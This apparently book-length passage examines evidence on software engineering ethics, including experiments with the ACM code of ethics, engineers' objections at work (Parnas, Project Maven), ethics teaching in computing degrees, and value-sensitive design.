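They wanted realistic dilemmas, but some of the software researchers they interviewed could not remember any of their own or seemed uncomfortable discussing them. So they took 82 posts about ethics from a website where software engineers ask each other for advice, and sorted them into six themes, such as user data and honesty to customers. From these they wrote 15 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, and they adapted six more from a 1998 study of business students. They kept 11 after a trial with nine graduate students. Because a code is not needed for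 easy questions, they gave preference to scenarios from the website on which people disagreed.

The participants were 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience, recruited through a survey company. Only 39 of the 105 developers (37%) knew that the ACM had a code, which is a poor result even for awareness, the lowest level of influence.

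All the participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned about half to read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The rest read that the ACM's code of ethics was the backbone, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then said what they would do in each vignette, and could choose "unsure" as a third answer.

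Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, for students or for professionals. The researchers tracked students' visits to the web page to check whether they had skipped the reading. Two students in the code group had neither opened the full code nor stayed on the page for 30 seconds, and excluding them did not change the result.

### One vignette in detail

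The emissions vignette resembles the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an official test. Participants answered as follows.

| Group | Option A | Unsure | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals who saw the code | 21 | 1 | 27 |
| Professionals who did not | 21 | 3 | 32 |
| Students who saw the code | 5 | 1 | 23 |
| Students who did not | 7 | 3 | 24 |

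Option A was to build the cheating software. The published counts give only the letters, but another result confirms this. Nineteen students recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them would build the software. Only 16 students chose anything other than B, so at least three of the 19 must have chosen B, which means B was not the option to build it.

Among the professionals, then, 21 of 49 who saw the code (42.9%) would have built it, against 21 of 56 who did not (37.5%). The difference is 5.4 percentage points in the wrong direction. How far chance could have moved that figure depends on its standard error:

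√(0.429 × 0.571 / 49 + 0.375 × 0.625 / 56) ≈ 0.096, or 9.6 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval for the code's effect on the share of developers who would cheat runs from −13 to +24 percentage points. The results are therefore consistent with the code making developers far more willing to cheat, but also with it cutting the share who would cheat from 37.5% to about 24%. Most people would call a code useful if it stopped roughly one in three of those who would otherwise cheat. Adding the students narrows the interval only to between −12 and +16 points.

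A study would need about 340 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point fall from that starting level. McNamara and colleagues had about 50 professionals per group and acknowledged that a larger sample might produce significant results. On four of the 11 vignettes, the share of the combined sample choosing option A differed by 11 to 13 points between those who saw the code and those who did not. Chance could easily account for all four differences, but a larger study would be needed to find out.

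The design also affects how to interpret the null result. The comparison group had just read that their company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general reminder about ethics. Participants also only said what they would do, with no deadline and no manager to disappoint. But they saw the code minutes before they decided, whereas a working developer may have last looked at it years ago, if ever. That timing should have made a large effect on their answers easier to detect, so a very large benefit is unlikely, though a moderate one remains possible.

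Of the 105 professionals across all groups, 100 said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation, yet 42 (40%) said they would have written software to cheat an emissions test.

### The students who knew about Volkswagen

The side result seems more hopeful, since none of the 19 students who recognised the scandal would build the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (27%). The researchers found this difference statistically significant (p = 0.013) and suggested that infamous news stories might influence developers where a code does not.

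That may be right, but knowledge of the Volkswagen case was not randomly assigned. Students who follow news about software scandals may already have cared more about ethics. They also knew how the case ended, with a bill of $30 billion by the time of the study, so they may have been avoiding a choice they knew to be disastrous rather than recognising a wrong. The lesson may not carry over to a dilemma without a famous precedent. The group was also small. Even if 15% of such students would build the software, a group of 19 would include none of them about one time in 20.

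Only one professional mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, so the study cannot show whether the same is true of working developers. A proper test would randomly assign developers to read either the Volkswagen story or an unrelated one, then present a different dilemma.

### What other evidence there is

Others have overstated the null result. NC State's press release was headlined *Code of Ethics Doesn’t Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), but in the text Murphy-Hill said only that the team was "unable to find any effect". *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) cited the experiment for the claim that the code had "no impact" on practitioners' work practices, although the experiment did not observe anybody at work.

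No direct replication seems to have followed. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, repeats the complaint from earlier studies that codes and similar frameworks often lack guidance people can act on. That is a plausible reason for a code to have little effect, but the complaint does not measure the effect.

Research on other occupations is slightly more encouraging. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect, including the study of business students on which they modelled their own. They also cite 1996 research on information systems employees, in which codes did little to prevent computer abuse and a person's tendency to deny responsibility mattered more.

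Company codes may influence behavior more than professional codes do. Adams, Tashchian and Shore, in *Codes of Ethics as Signals for Ethical Behavior* (2001), surveyed 465 people at companies with a code and 301 at companies without one. Those at companies with a code rated their managers and colleagues as more ethical and felt more supported in behaving ethically. But companies that already behave well may simply be more likely to write a code, and the survey measured employees' opinions of their colleagues rather than conduct. Still, employees have more reason to follow a company code than the ACM's, because their employer can promote or dismiss them.

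*Ethical Codes of Conduct and Organizational Context* compared organisations' own codes of ethics with professional codes in a survey of 613 American management accountants. Accountants whose organisation had its own code perceived less wrongdoing there, but professional codes made no difference to how much they perceived. Neither kind of code made accountants more likely to report the wrongdoing they saw.

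## What happens when engineers object

Under the ACM's code, a programmer should put the public good first, but her employer decides what to release. Developers in the experiment on the code only had to say what they would do. At work, an objection has to reach somebody who can change the product, and that person needs a reason to listen.

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what came of those concerns. In mid-2022, 115 people answered the survey, and 21 of them also gave interviews. They had been coding for 17 years on average. Military uses worried the most people (17), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). The researchers left "ethics" undefined, so the concerns ranged from a single bug to the existence of an industry.

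### From a concern to a decision

The more of the business a concern called into question, the harder it was to resolve. Four of the interviews show the range.

| What the engineer questioned | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | Suspect results in safety simulations for construction cranes | The company investigated and traced them to a data entry error |
| A feature | Rounded map coordinates that would wrongly deny some people insurance | The client refused to change it and the engineer quit |
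| A product | A model to find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt | The engineer left and doubted the firm could finish without him |
| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in raising it |

The crane and insurance cases involved the same engineer, so his persuasiveness does not explain the difference. In the crane case, several recent accidents had made everyone nervous, and his company badly wanted accurate simulations. In the insurance case, he proposed that the software answer "maybe" for properties near a boundary so somebody could check them. The client told him she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him.

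An objection can fail even when a manager agrees with it. Another engineer's boss wanted a workplace app to show where employees were at all times, although most had installed it on their own phones. The engineer suggested turning tracking off whenever a phone left the work site. His manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but said the fix was too much work. The engineer resigned and later heard that the client had cancelled the project. He thought a resignation could make a consulting firm look incapable of managing its work, so the client may have cancelled for that reason rather than to protect employees' privacy.

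Ethical objections could be more effective when paired with a practical reason. A researcher told managers that he was worried about bias and surveillance from facial identification, and also argued that the team was too understaffed to build it. The team switched to facial verification, the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person. An engineer on hospital software refused to rush out an update that might endanger patients, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management reconsidered. But when one contractor turned down a job, the company hired someone else, and he wished he had taken the job and done it badly. Another respondent did roughly that with a system for getting past spam filters.

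These accounts cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited partly through channels devoted to software ethics, and people with a memorable dispute were more likely to reply. Only one interviewee worked for a Big Tech company at the time.

### How often objections succeed

Broader surveys give a more mixed picture. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, 68 of 181 practitioners (38%) said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. Of the 121 who saw ethical issues in their employer's software, 30 said they could rarely or never intervene. Of the 116 who answered a question about raising issues with senior colleagues, 31 said that doing so rarely or never influenced the final product.

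The other respondents, nearly three-quarters, reported more influence than that, which is better than the interviews would suggest. One likely reason is that many of the issues were small. For example, respondents mentioned missing tests for screen readers, and a company can add those without giving up revenue. Respondents who frequently spoke up also reported more influence. Speaking up may work, or people may stay quiet in companies where they expect to be ignored.

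For *A New Digital Divide?* (2025), Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed 421 developers in the San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2024. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. The researchers also asked what developers would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that could be used to surveil citizens. About 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

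The example is so broad that it could cover a log of who enters an office building, so not all of the 74% agreed to something sinister. But the share who would refuse in practice is probably below 26%, because that figure includes people who would only take the matter to a superior, and because refusing in a survey has no consequences.

### What gives engineers leverage, and what removes it

Engineers have power mainly because they are hard to replace. *Global Software Engineering in the Age of GitHub and Zoom* (2021) calls tech workers "a scarce and valuable asset". One of Widder's interviewees remembered that every developer he knew who lost a job in the 2008 crash had a new one within a week or two. Developers were less confident by early 2026. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (February 2026) quotes Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax software company,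 on their fear that they might not find another job. Layoffs therefore leave even the engineers who keep their jobs with less power to object.

High pay can make it easier or harder for engineers to object. Savings made it easier for some of Widder's respondents to leave, as did a life insurance payout for one and supportive parents for another. Duca thought that pay and job security kept most developers quiet. The form of the pay probably matters too, because an engineer who resigns keeps her savings but normally loses her unvested shares.

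Immigration status can matter more than money. A worker on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled foreign employees, usually has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. An interviewee familiar with the system said people in that position take whatever job is available. Others feared bad references. After one person raised a concern, a director told them their career in the aid sector was more or less over.

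The law gives limited protection to engineers who object. American employers can generally dismiss someone for refusing a lawful task. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report suspected lawbreaking, and many of the products that worried these engineers were legal. Going to the press is risky for anyone who has signed a confidentiality agreement. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* made most of its questions optional because so many respondents were expected to be bound by one.

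Engineers have more power when they act together, because a company that can replace one person may be unable to replace a whole team. Yet hardly any of Widder's participants mentioned unions. One had tried to organise a union, but was the only person doing so.

### Parnas and missile defence

The opponents of missile defence software in the 1980s had expertise and publicity but were too few to stop the work. Their organisation, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), grew out of a mailing list about nuclear war that began in 1981 at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto.

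The founders of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) were fairly safe. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) reports that Xerox's managers neither supported the activism nor threatened anyone over it. Members of another Silicon Valley group who worked on defence contracts risked losing their security clearances. CPSR also presented its activism as a moral choice rather than a labour action, which helped its members avoid retaliation but gave up the threat of a strike.

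In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon known as "Star Wars", which was meant to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. CPSR argued that nobody could write software reliable enough for the job. It gained an important ally in David Parnas, a software engineering researcher who sat on the programme's computing panel and resigned on 28 June 1985. His was the first known resignation by a scientist the programme had hired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*.

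Parnas had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and had no general objection to weapons. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) set out his technical objections. Programmers would have to write the software without knowing how the enemy's missiles and decoys would behave. They could not test it under realistic conditions before the war it was built for, and that war would be too short for anyone to fix a bug. Other military software became reliable only through repairs in the field. Parnas mentioned debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

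Charles Seitz, who stayed on the panel, answered Parnas at a 1985 debate that CPSR sponsored at MIT, arguing that engineers could make the system reliable by dividing it into a hierarchy of modules. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, summed up the exchange as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it", and judged Parnas essentially right. Dividing the system into modules makes it easier to test each part, but testers still wouldn't know what an enemy would do.

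The resignation did not stop the programme. Parnas testified to a congressional committee that December (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*), but the panel he had left, the Eastport Study Group (1986), disagreed with him and concluded that the software was feasible. *Speaking as scientists* found that physicists reached some consensus on missile defence while computing professionals stayed divided. Officials could therefore find a computing expert who supported the programme.

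The programme cost $22 billion over eight years. Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the space-based defence was never built, but the end of the Cold War was probably a bigger reason for that than the software critics were. The idea later returned. Bowyer describes how the Bush administration was willing in 2001 to deploy some missile defences before testing was complete, reasoning that even a faulty system would make an adversary think twice. Parnas's argument does little to counter that reasoning, which doesn't depend on the software working.

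CPSR may have had more success with the FBI. Finn and DuPont credit its analysis with persuading the bureau to drop a planned upgrade to its national crime database, although their source is CPSR's president at the time. After 1989, CPSR struggled to agree on a purpose, raise money and keep its activists. It dissolved in 2013, as announced in the Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*.

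### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

Google's employees objected in the large numbers that CPSR lacked. Google supplied some of the technology for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. In spring 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Days later it published its AI principles, which included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

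The protest therefore quickly changed a decision. The employees had skills that competitors wanted, and the press was paying attention. Google could also afford to give up the contract, which was tiny for a company whose parent took in more than $100 billion a year. By contrast, the engineer at the payday lender would have had to ask his employer to give up its entire income.

Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir, a data analysis company that had already kept a US immigration enforcement contract despite objections from its own staff. Widder and colleagues quote its chief executive, Alex Karp, as saying that some of his favourite employees had left over that work.

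Google removed its pledge on 4 February 2025, six years and eight months after making it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on national security. In the revised principles, Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law, but it no longer listed uses it would refuse.

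Google could easily withdraw the pledge because it was only company policy, and the employees whose 2018 protest had prompted it had no vote on its removal. They had also lost some of their leverage. Google announced 12,000 layoffs in January 2023, and in April 2024 it dismissed about 50 workers, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. Growing competition for military AI contracts may also have contributed to the reversal, and it is hard to say which reason mattered most.

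### Vardi's reversal and the case for regulation

Moshe Vardi, one of the Rice professors who had opposed licensing in Texas, thinks pay explains why so few engineers protest. In *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, he cites Upton Sinclair's remark that a man struggles to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. Vardi's example is Uber under its former chief executive Travis Kalanick, where he says many employees knew about the company's misconduct and kept working there. A whistleblower leaked more than 124,000 company files, but not until 2022.

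In *How To Be An Ethical Technologist*, Vardi argues that the biggest problem in computing is powerful companies that make their money from personal data and targeted advertising. He calls this business model legal, enormously profitable and unethical. A conscientious engineer at such a company can improve a feature without addressing the main problem, or she can object to the business that pays her.

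In January 2019 he dismissed talk of an ethics crisis in computing. If society disliked the surveillance business model, he wrote, the remedy was laws and regulations, not "an ethics outrage". About five years later he said he had been partly wrong. He still wants the laws, but he no longer thinks they excuse individuals from asking whether it is ethical to work for Big Tech, a question he answers with "It depends."

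His explanation for the silence is only partly convincing. In Miklian and Hoelscher's survey, 78% of developers agreed that technology can unintentionally undermine democratic ideals, and over half regretted something they had worked on. Most of them seem to understand the problem well enough. If pay has an effect, it probably makes people go along with work they already doubt, and explaining the ethics to them again would do little to change that.

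There are still good reasons to favor law, as Vardi did in 2019. A law against collecting location data applies to every competitor, so a company that stops does not lose business to one that continues. It also binds whoever replaces an engineer who quits. Engineers also disagree with one another. One of Widder's interviewees turned against weapons work after becoming a Buddhist, while Parnas was happy to help build weapons that worked. Elected legislators have a better claim to settle such disputes than the employees who are hardest to replace. Miklian and Hoelscher add that blaming developers can help executives avoid responsibility.

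For products that are legal and profitable, regulation is probably the better main remedy. But regulators often depend on insiders to tell them what a company or a system is doing, as the Uber leak and Parnas's testimony show. Regulation is also weaker when the government is the customer, as it was for missile defence and Maven. Congress could have stopped funding missile defence software after hearing Parnas in 1985, but it didn't.

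## Ethics teaching in computing degrees

Universities gave computer ethicists a chance to reach engineers before employers did. Students could argue about a case study with at most a grade at risk, whereas a programmer who objects to a product may be risking her job. American computing degrees have included ethics since the 1980s, and researchers have tested some of the teaching fairly carefully. However, most of their tests end soon after the teaching and measure what students think or what they report about themselves.

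### How ethics entered the curriculum

The 1990 accreditation requirement came from a board that the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society had set up in the mid-1980s. The board required departments to teach something about ethics but did not specify what. ImpactCS, a project funded by the National Science Foundation in the mid-1990s, tried to supply the content. Its members wanted to make ethics and social impact a tenth subject area of computer science. The 1991 curriculum guidelines had listed nine, including operating systems and databases. ImpactCS also proposed a grid for planning lessons, with ethical issues such as privacy along one side and levels of society, from one person to the whole world, along the other. A class on the CueCat could begin with what a single reader wants to keep private and then move to what a government could do with a whole country's reading records.

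The 2013 edition of the two societies' guidelines gave social and professional issues 16 of its 308 core lecture hours, or about 5%, and those hours also had to cover intellectual property and communication skills. The 2023 edition has an area called Society, Ethics, and the Profession, which departments are supposed to spread across the degree. Amruth Kumar, a co-chair of the ACM's steering committee, says in IT Brew's *Why Prof Amruth Kumar wants to make ethics unavoidable in computer science* (2024) that a database class should also discuss the privacy and security of the data.

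Departments can ignore the guidelines, but those that want accreditation must satisfy ABET, the current accreditor. ABET expects graduates to be able to make judgements based on legal and ethical principles, and the curriculum to cover the effects of computing on individuals, organisations and society. It sets no minimum hours for this, so a few lectures and a graded assignment are probably enough.

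Accreditation is also voluntary, and many departments require no ethics at all. Weichert, Kim and colleagues (2025) checked the degree requirements of 250 computer science programmes around the world for *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'*. Only 33% required a computing ethics course, and almost half did not offer one. Dougherty (2026) points out in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* that this count leaves out ethics taught inside technical courses. *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science* (2026) included such teaching and found that 55% of a sample of 100 American programmes required ethics, with accreditation a major reason. About 35 years after ethics became a condition of accreditation, students at nearly half of these programmes could still graduate without studying it.

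Existing courses cover some topics much better than others. *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (2021) reports that Fiesler, Garrett and Beard analysed 202 technology ethics courses in 2020. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) notes that just over half of the syllabi Fiesler and colleagues examined discussed privacy and surveillance, but none dealt with military uses of technology. Military work was the most common worry among the engineers that Widder and colleagues surveyed.

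### A separate course or modules in technical ones

A separate ethics course has its own teacher and typically about 40 hours of class time. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) cites a crowdsourced list of more than 300 such classes. But when ethics is taught separately, students may decide it has nothing to do with programming.

Harvard began trying an alternative in 2017. Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2018) explain in *Embedded EthiCS* that even students committed to ethics quickly lost sight of it when given a technical design task. They therefore added short ethics modules to existing computer science courses, 14 of them in the first three semesters. For each module, the course's professor and a philosopher, usually a doctoral student, choose an ethical problem that arises from the technical material. The philosopher then teaches one or two classes on it and sets an assignment.

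Modules are short. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, 2022) examines a similar programme at Northeastern University in Boston, where most modules took two classes of 100 minutes each. A student would need about 12 modules to get as much class time as a separate course provides. Grosz and colleagues expect repetition to make up for this, because students who meet ethics in course after course should come to see it as a normal part of the job.

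By the end of 2023, Harvard had added ethics modules to every major area of undergraduate computer science except the theory of computation, by Dougherty's count. Theory teachers say they have no time. Dougherty replies that machine learning teachers were just as busy, and suggests a 15-minute discussion after the proof of Rice's theorem. The theorem shows that no program can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether it behaves in a given way. Students could then look for products advertised as doing this. The exercise suits automated code review better than content moderation, which Dougherty also lists, because the theorem applies to programs, not to what people post. Dougherty found no published module built around a result like Rice's theorem, so the effect of such a module on students is unknown.

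### One module, from lecture to homework

In the autumn of 2021 the philosopher Meica Magnani taught the module in Northeastern's course on the foundations of AI. She began with the Moral Machine, an MIT website where visitors choose what a self-driving car should do when it is bound to kill someone, such as go straight and hit two jaywalkers or swerve and hit one person crossing legally. Students discussed such cases in small groups, and then discussed whether a survey of public intuition is a good guide for programming cars. After a short lecture on stakeholder analysis, they worked out whose interests self-driving cars affect, how those interests conflict and which technical or policy changes might help.

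The second class was about bias in automated decisions, and only 15 of its 100 minutes were lecture. Groups of students looked at real systems, such as facial recognition and a tool that one Pennsylvania county uses to screen reports of child neglect. They tried to trace possible biases to the institution's goals, the designers, or training data that reflects past injustice.

For homework, each student had to choose an AI application, such as autonomous weapons or domestic robots, name the people it would affect directly and indirectly, describe how their values might conflict, and imagine the worst outcome of its widespread use. The task took about an hour and was part of the following week's problem set. Computer science teaching assistants graded it with a rubric that Magnani had written.

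This gave students useful practice in noticing problems, but they did not have to write a requirement, change code or persuade a manager. An assignment in Harvard's machine learning course went further by requiring students to design an algorithm for fair hiring and defend their choices.

### What the tests of modules measured

Kopec and colleagues surveyed students before and after the modules in five Northeastern courses. They registered their hypotheses in advance and collected 189 usable pairs of answers, from about 44% of the students enrolled. Students rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

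| Statement, shortened | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 | 0.43 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | 0.33 |
| Whatever the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 | −0.39 |
| Designers need experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 | 0.17 |
| Before enrolling, I was sure I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 | Not reported |

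The effect sizes look larger than the changes in the averages because this measure normally leaves out students whose answers stayed the same. It ranks the remaining changes by size and compares the rises with the falls. A value of 0.43 means that rises made up about 71.5% of the sum of the ranks and falls 28.5%, a difference of 43 points. The value could be just as high even if most students' answers had not changed.

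The last statement in the table was a check, because no module can change how sure someone felt before enrolling. Agreement with it still rose by 0.08 points, as much as for the second statement and slightly more than for the fourth. Only responses to the first and third statements changed significantly more than responses to the check. Subtracting 0.08 from the strongest result leaves a gain of about a quarter of a point. The study had no control group, so the rest of the course or the news may also explain part of that gain. However, more than 60% of students had given the best possible answer to the second and fourth statements before the module, which left little room for improvement.

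Students also agreed, with an average of 4.03, that the module had motivated them to help address ethical concerns in their careers. Kopec and colleagues acknowledge that only a study following students into work could show whether such effects last.

There are signs that the effects of ethics teaching soon fade. In two studies summarised by Abdalla and colleagues, Horton and colleagues measured students' interest in ethics and their confidence in dealing with ethical issues. Both rose after first-year students took a module. Taking several modules in one semester raised confidence no more than taking one. Scores then fell between semesters, and a later module restored them. This is a good reason to spread modules across a degree, but it also suggests that the gains may not last through a 40-year career without further teaching.

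The effects of teaching students about past disasters might last longer. In the experiment on the ACM's code, none of the students who recognised the Volkswagen scandal would build the cheating software. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023) nevertheless write in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* that most ethics courses concentrate on conceptual skills. They tried a more factual exercise at Carnegie Mellon University, where students explored a database of more than 400 incidents in which AI had caused or nearly caused harm, and teams of four then looked for one it had missed. Afterwards the students better understood how serious such harms are. But they had chosen an optional course on the subject, and the exercise was designed to raise awareness, so it cannot show what they would refuse to build.

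### Courses and conduct at work

Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring conduct in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*. They surveyed 464 computing students and professionals in the United States and asked those with industry experience whether they had noticed an ethical problem at work and done anything about it.

People who had taken an ethics or professionalism course were more confident that they could handle ethical issues (a standardised coefficient of 0.30, where 0 means no relationship) and that workplaces would respond to concerns (0.27). People who had acted on a concern were also more confident on both counts, but the links were weaker (0.16 and 0.21). The analysis does not show that people who took a course acted on concerns more often. Acting on a concern may also have produced the confidence, since an engineer whose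 manager once listened to her has good reason to think that workplaces respond.

Those who had taken a course also agreed somewhat more with statements such as the claim that computing can solve any problem given enough resources (0.17). Padiyath and colleagues worry that courses may be teaching students to treat ethics as a technical puzzle. That attitude would do little harm when a team is deciding how long to keep server logs, but it would prepare students poorly for deciding whether a product should exist.

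### Cech's study of engineering students

A degree can also teach students that ethics does not matter much. For *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech followed 326 engineering students at MIT, Smith College, Olin College and the University of Massachusetts from their first year until 18 months after graduation. Cech reports that their concern for public welfare fell during their degrees and did not return among those who went into engineering jobs.

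Cech's *Trained to Disengage?* (2010), an earlier paper on 245 students from the same project, reports the size of the fall. Students rated how important different things were to a successful career, on a scale from 1 to 5. Between the first and third years, the rating for professional and ethical responsibilities fell only from 4.31 to 4.19. Understanding the consequences of technology fell from 4.39 to 3.94, and understanding how people use machines fell from 4.28 to 3.55. Students still endorsed professional duty in general, but they placed less importance on understanding the people it is meant to protect and how technology affects them.

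Cech attributes this loss of concern to a culture that treats social questions as irrelevant to "real" engineering and values technical skills above social ones. Students who thought their programme emphasised ethics, policy and broad education tended to lose less concern. However, models that used this emphasis to predict the overall changes explained only about 4 to 6% of the variation. Students also judged the emphasis themselves, so those who cared more may have noticed it more.

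The study's bigger weakness is that Cech did not compare engineers with students of other subjects, who may also become less idealistic by their third year. It is good evidence that concern fell, but weaker evidence that engineering education caused the fall. The students in the 2010 paper also started in 2003, long before Harvard's modules, and were studying engineering in general. In *Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues*, Cech told IEEE Spectrum that a single ethics course, kept apart from the technical content, may be part of the problem.

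### Choosing an employer

A job search is often the first time students' ethical views can cost them money. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, nearly all from universities that required some ethics teaching. On average, respondents ranked ethical concerns last among six job-search considerations (5.01) and pay first (2.31). About two-thirds had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

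The survey also checked whether respondents' concerns conflicted with the companies they had applied to, and showed them examples of what those companies had done. Of those with a conflict, 55% said they were now less likely to apply. That is more than the ranking would suggest, although respondents did not have to act on their answer. Others cited the salary, the prestige or the job market, and one said they would have taken any internship to avoid becoming homeless.

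The survey had no comparison group that had never studied ethics, so it cannot show whether the teaching made any difference. It does suggest that respondents underestimated how many others shared their concern about privacy. 22% felt strong concern about working for a company that violates privacy, but they thought that only 1% of people in the field did. A teacher could easily correct this misperception by polling the class.

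### Why the teaching may have little effect

Students may see ethics as optional. Padiyath's participants rated the importance of technical training at 5.20 out of 6 and ethics training at 4.63. Both ratings are high, so most participants do not dismiss ethics, but students are likely to put technical training first when they lack time for both.

Another obstacle is a shortage of suitable teachers. Kopec and colleagues describe a circle in which crowded degrees have no room for a full ethics course, so departments have no reason to hire anyone who could teach one. Many computer scientists lack the training to teach ethics, and many would rather not. Some also resist because people define "ethics" so differently, according to Georgia Tech. Modules ease the problem by bringing in philosophers, but departments need money to pay for them, which Northeastern had through a Mozilla Foundation grant.

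Employers' priorities probably matter most. Abdalla and colleagues cite interviews at the University of Colorado Boulder in which students thought that employers did not value ethics. A student who practises programming problems instead of doing the ethics reading is probably right that this will do more to help her get hired. Employers' priorities would also help explain why concern did not return among Cech's graduates once they had engineering jobs. The evidence is mostly about what students believe employers want, but those beliefs guide their choices.

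Maner, who named the field, wanted universities to teach computer ethics because computers raise new moral problems that deserve study, whether or not the courses improved anyone's behaviour. In *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* (1996), he called the connection between right knowledge and right conduct "elusive" and compared hoping for it to studying religion in order to become more spiritual, which he thought might work for some people, but not reliably. The study of new moral problems is a respectable reason to offer a course, but accreditors and curriculum committees want graduates who can apply what they learn.

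Defenders of ethics teaching argue more convincingly that new graduates rarely have the authority to apply what they have learned. If a junior engineer proposes removing the location field from a clinic's booking app and her manager refuses, the product will be the same as if she had never taken the course. Even the experienced engineers Widder interviewed had often lost such arguments. It would therefore be unfair to judge a course by the products its graduates' employers release.

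But a junior engineer can check why a form asks for each piece of data, write a test for what the server logs contain, or tell her manager that something worries her. To find out whether teaching makes engineers more likely to do these things, a university could add an ethics module to randomly chosen sections of a course. It could then ask all the students, a few years into their careers, about the last concern they had at work and what they did about it. Northeastern taught two sections each of its AI and cybersecurity courses in the semester of the study, but all four got the module.

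## Design methods for building values into software

Engineers who can recognize an ethical problem still need a way to translate it into requirements they can build and test. Researchers have been developing methods for this since the 1970s. Participatory design involves a system's future users in designing it. Value sensitive design considers the values of everyone the system affects, including people who never use it. Privacy by design focuses on privacy alone and builds in protections from the start. All three give a team more practical guidance than a code of ethics does, but researchers, rather than ordinary software companies, ran most of the published projects.

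### Participatory design in Scandinavia

Participatory design grew out of industrial relations. In the early 1970s the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union, whose members expected computers to change their jobs. The union wanted to understand the new systems well enough to bargain over them. It later negotiated agreements that gave workers information about planned systems and representatives to deal with those systems.

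In the 1980s a project called UTOPIA went further and designed new tools. Newspapers were moving page layout onto computers, and typographers feared for their craft. Researchers studied how the typographers worked, then built mock-ups of the equipment from cheap materials such as paper and cardboard. The typographers acted out their work with the mock-ups and pointed out problems, and the group revised the mock-ups and tried again. Typographers could therefore spot a flaw, such as a screen too small for a whole page, without reading a software specification.

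*Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces* (2024) describes the ideal as democratic decision-making, in which researchers, designers and the people a design affects contribute equally. In Scandinavia, strong unions gave that ideal some force because they could bargain with employers over changes at work. Patients who use a clinic's booking app have no union to bargain for them, so a company can invite them to a workshop and still build what it had already planned.

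### The three investigations of value sensitive design

Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington developed value sensitive design in the 1990s for use with any technology. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as anything people "consider important in life". Their examples include clean air, nice manners and morning tea.

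The method combines three kinds of investigation, and designers are supposed to move back and forth between them. In the conceptual investigation, they work out whom the system affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In the empirical investigation, they use interviews, surveys, observation and other social science methods to learn how people see those values and whether a design works for them. In the technical investigation, they examine the technology itself. For example, a video link between offices can show a blurred picture, which protects the privacy of people in view, or a sharp one, which makes it easier for colleagues to see who is around.

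### Redesigning cookie consent in Mozilla

Friedman, Daniel Howe and Edward Felten tried the method on web browsers. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser to recognise the visitor later. A third-party cookie comes from another company, often an advertiser, which can use it to follow the visitor from site to site. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of websites collecting personal data neither told visitors nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll the same year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask.

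The conceptual investigation examined what informed consent means. The team drew partly on the Belmont Report, a set of American guidelines for research on human subjects, and arrived at five conditions for it.
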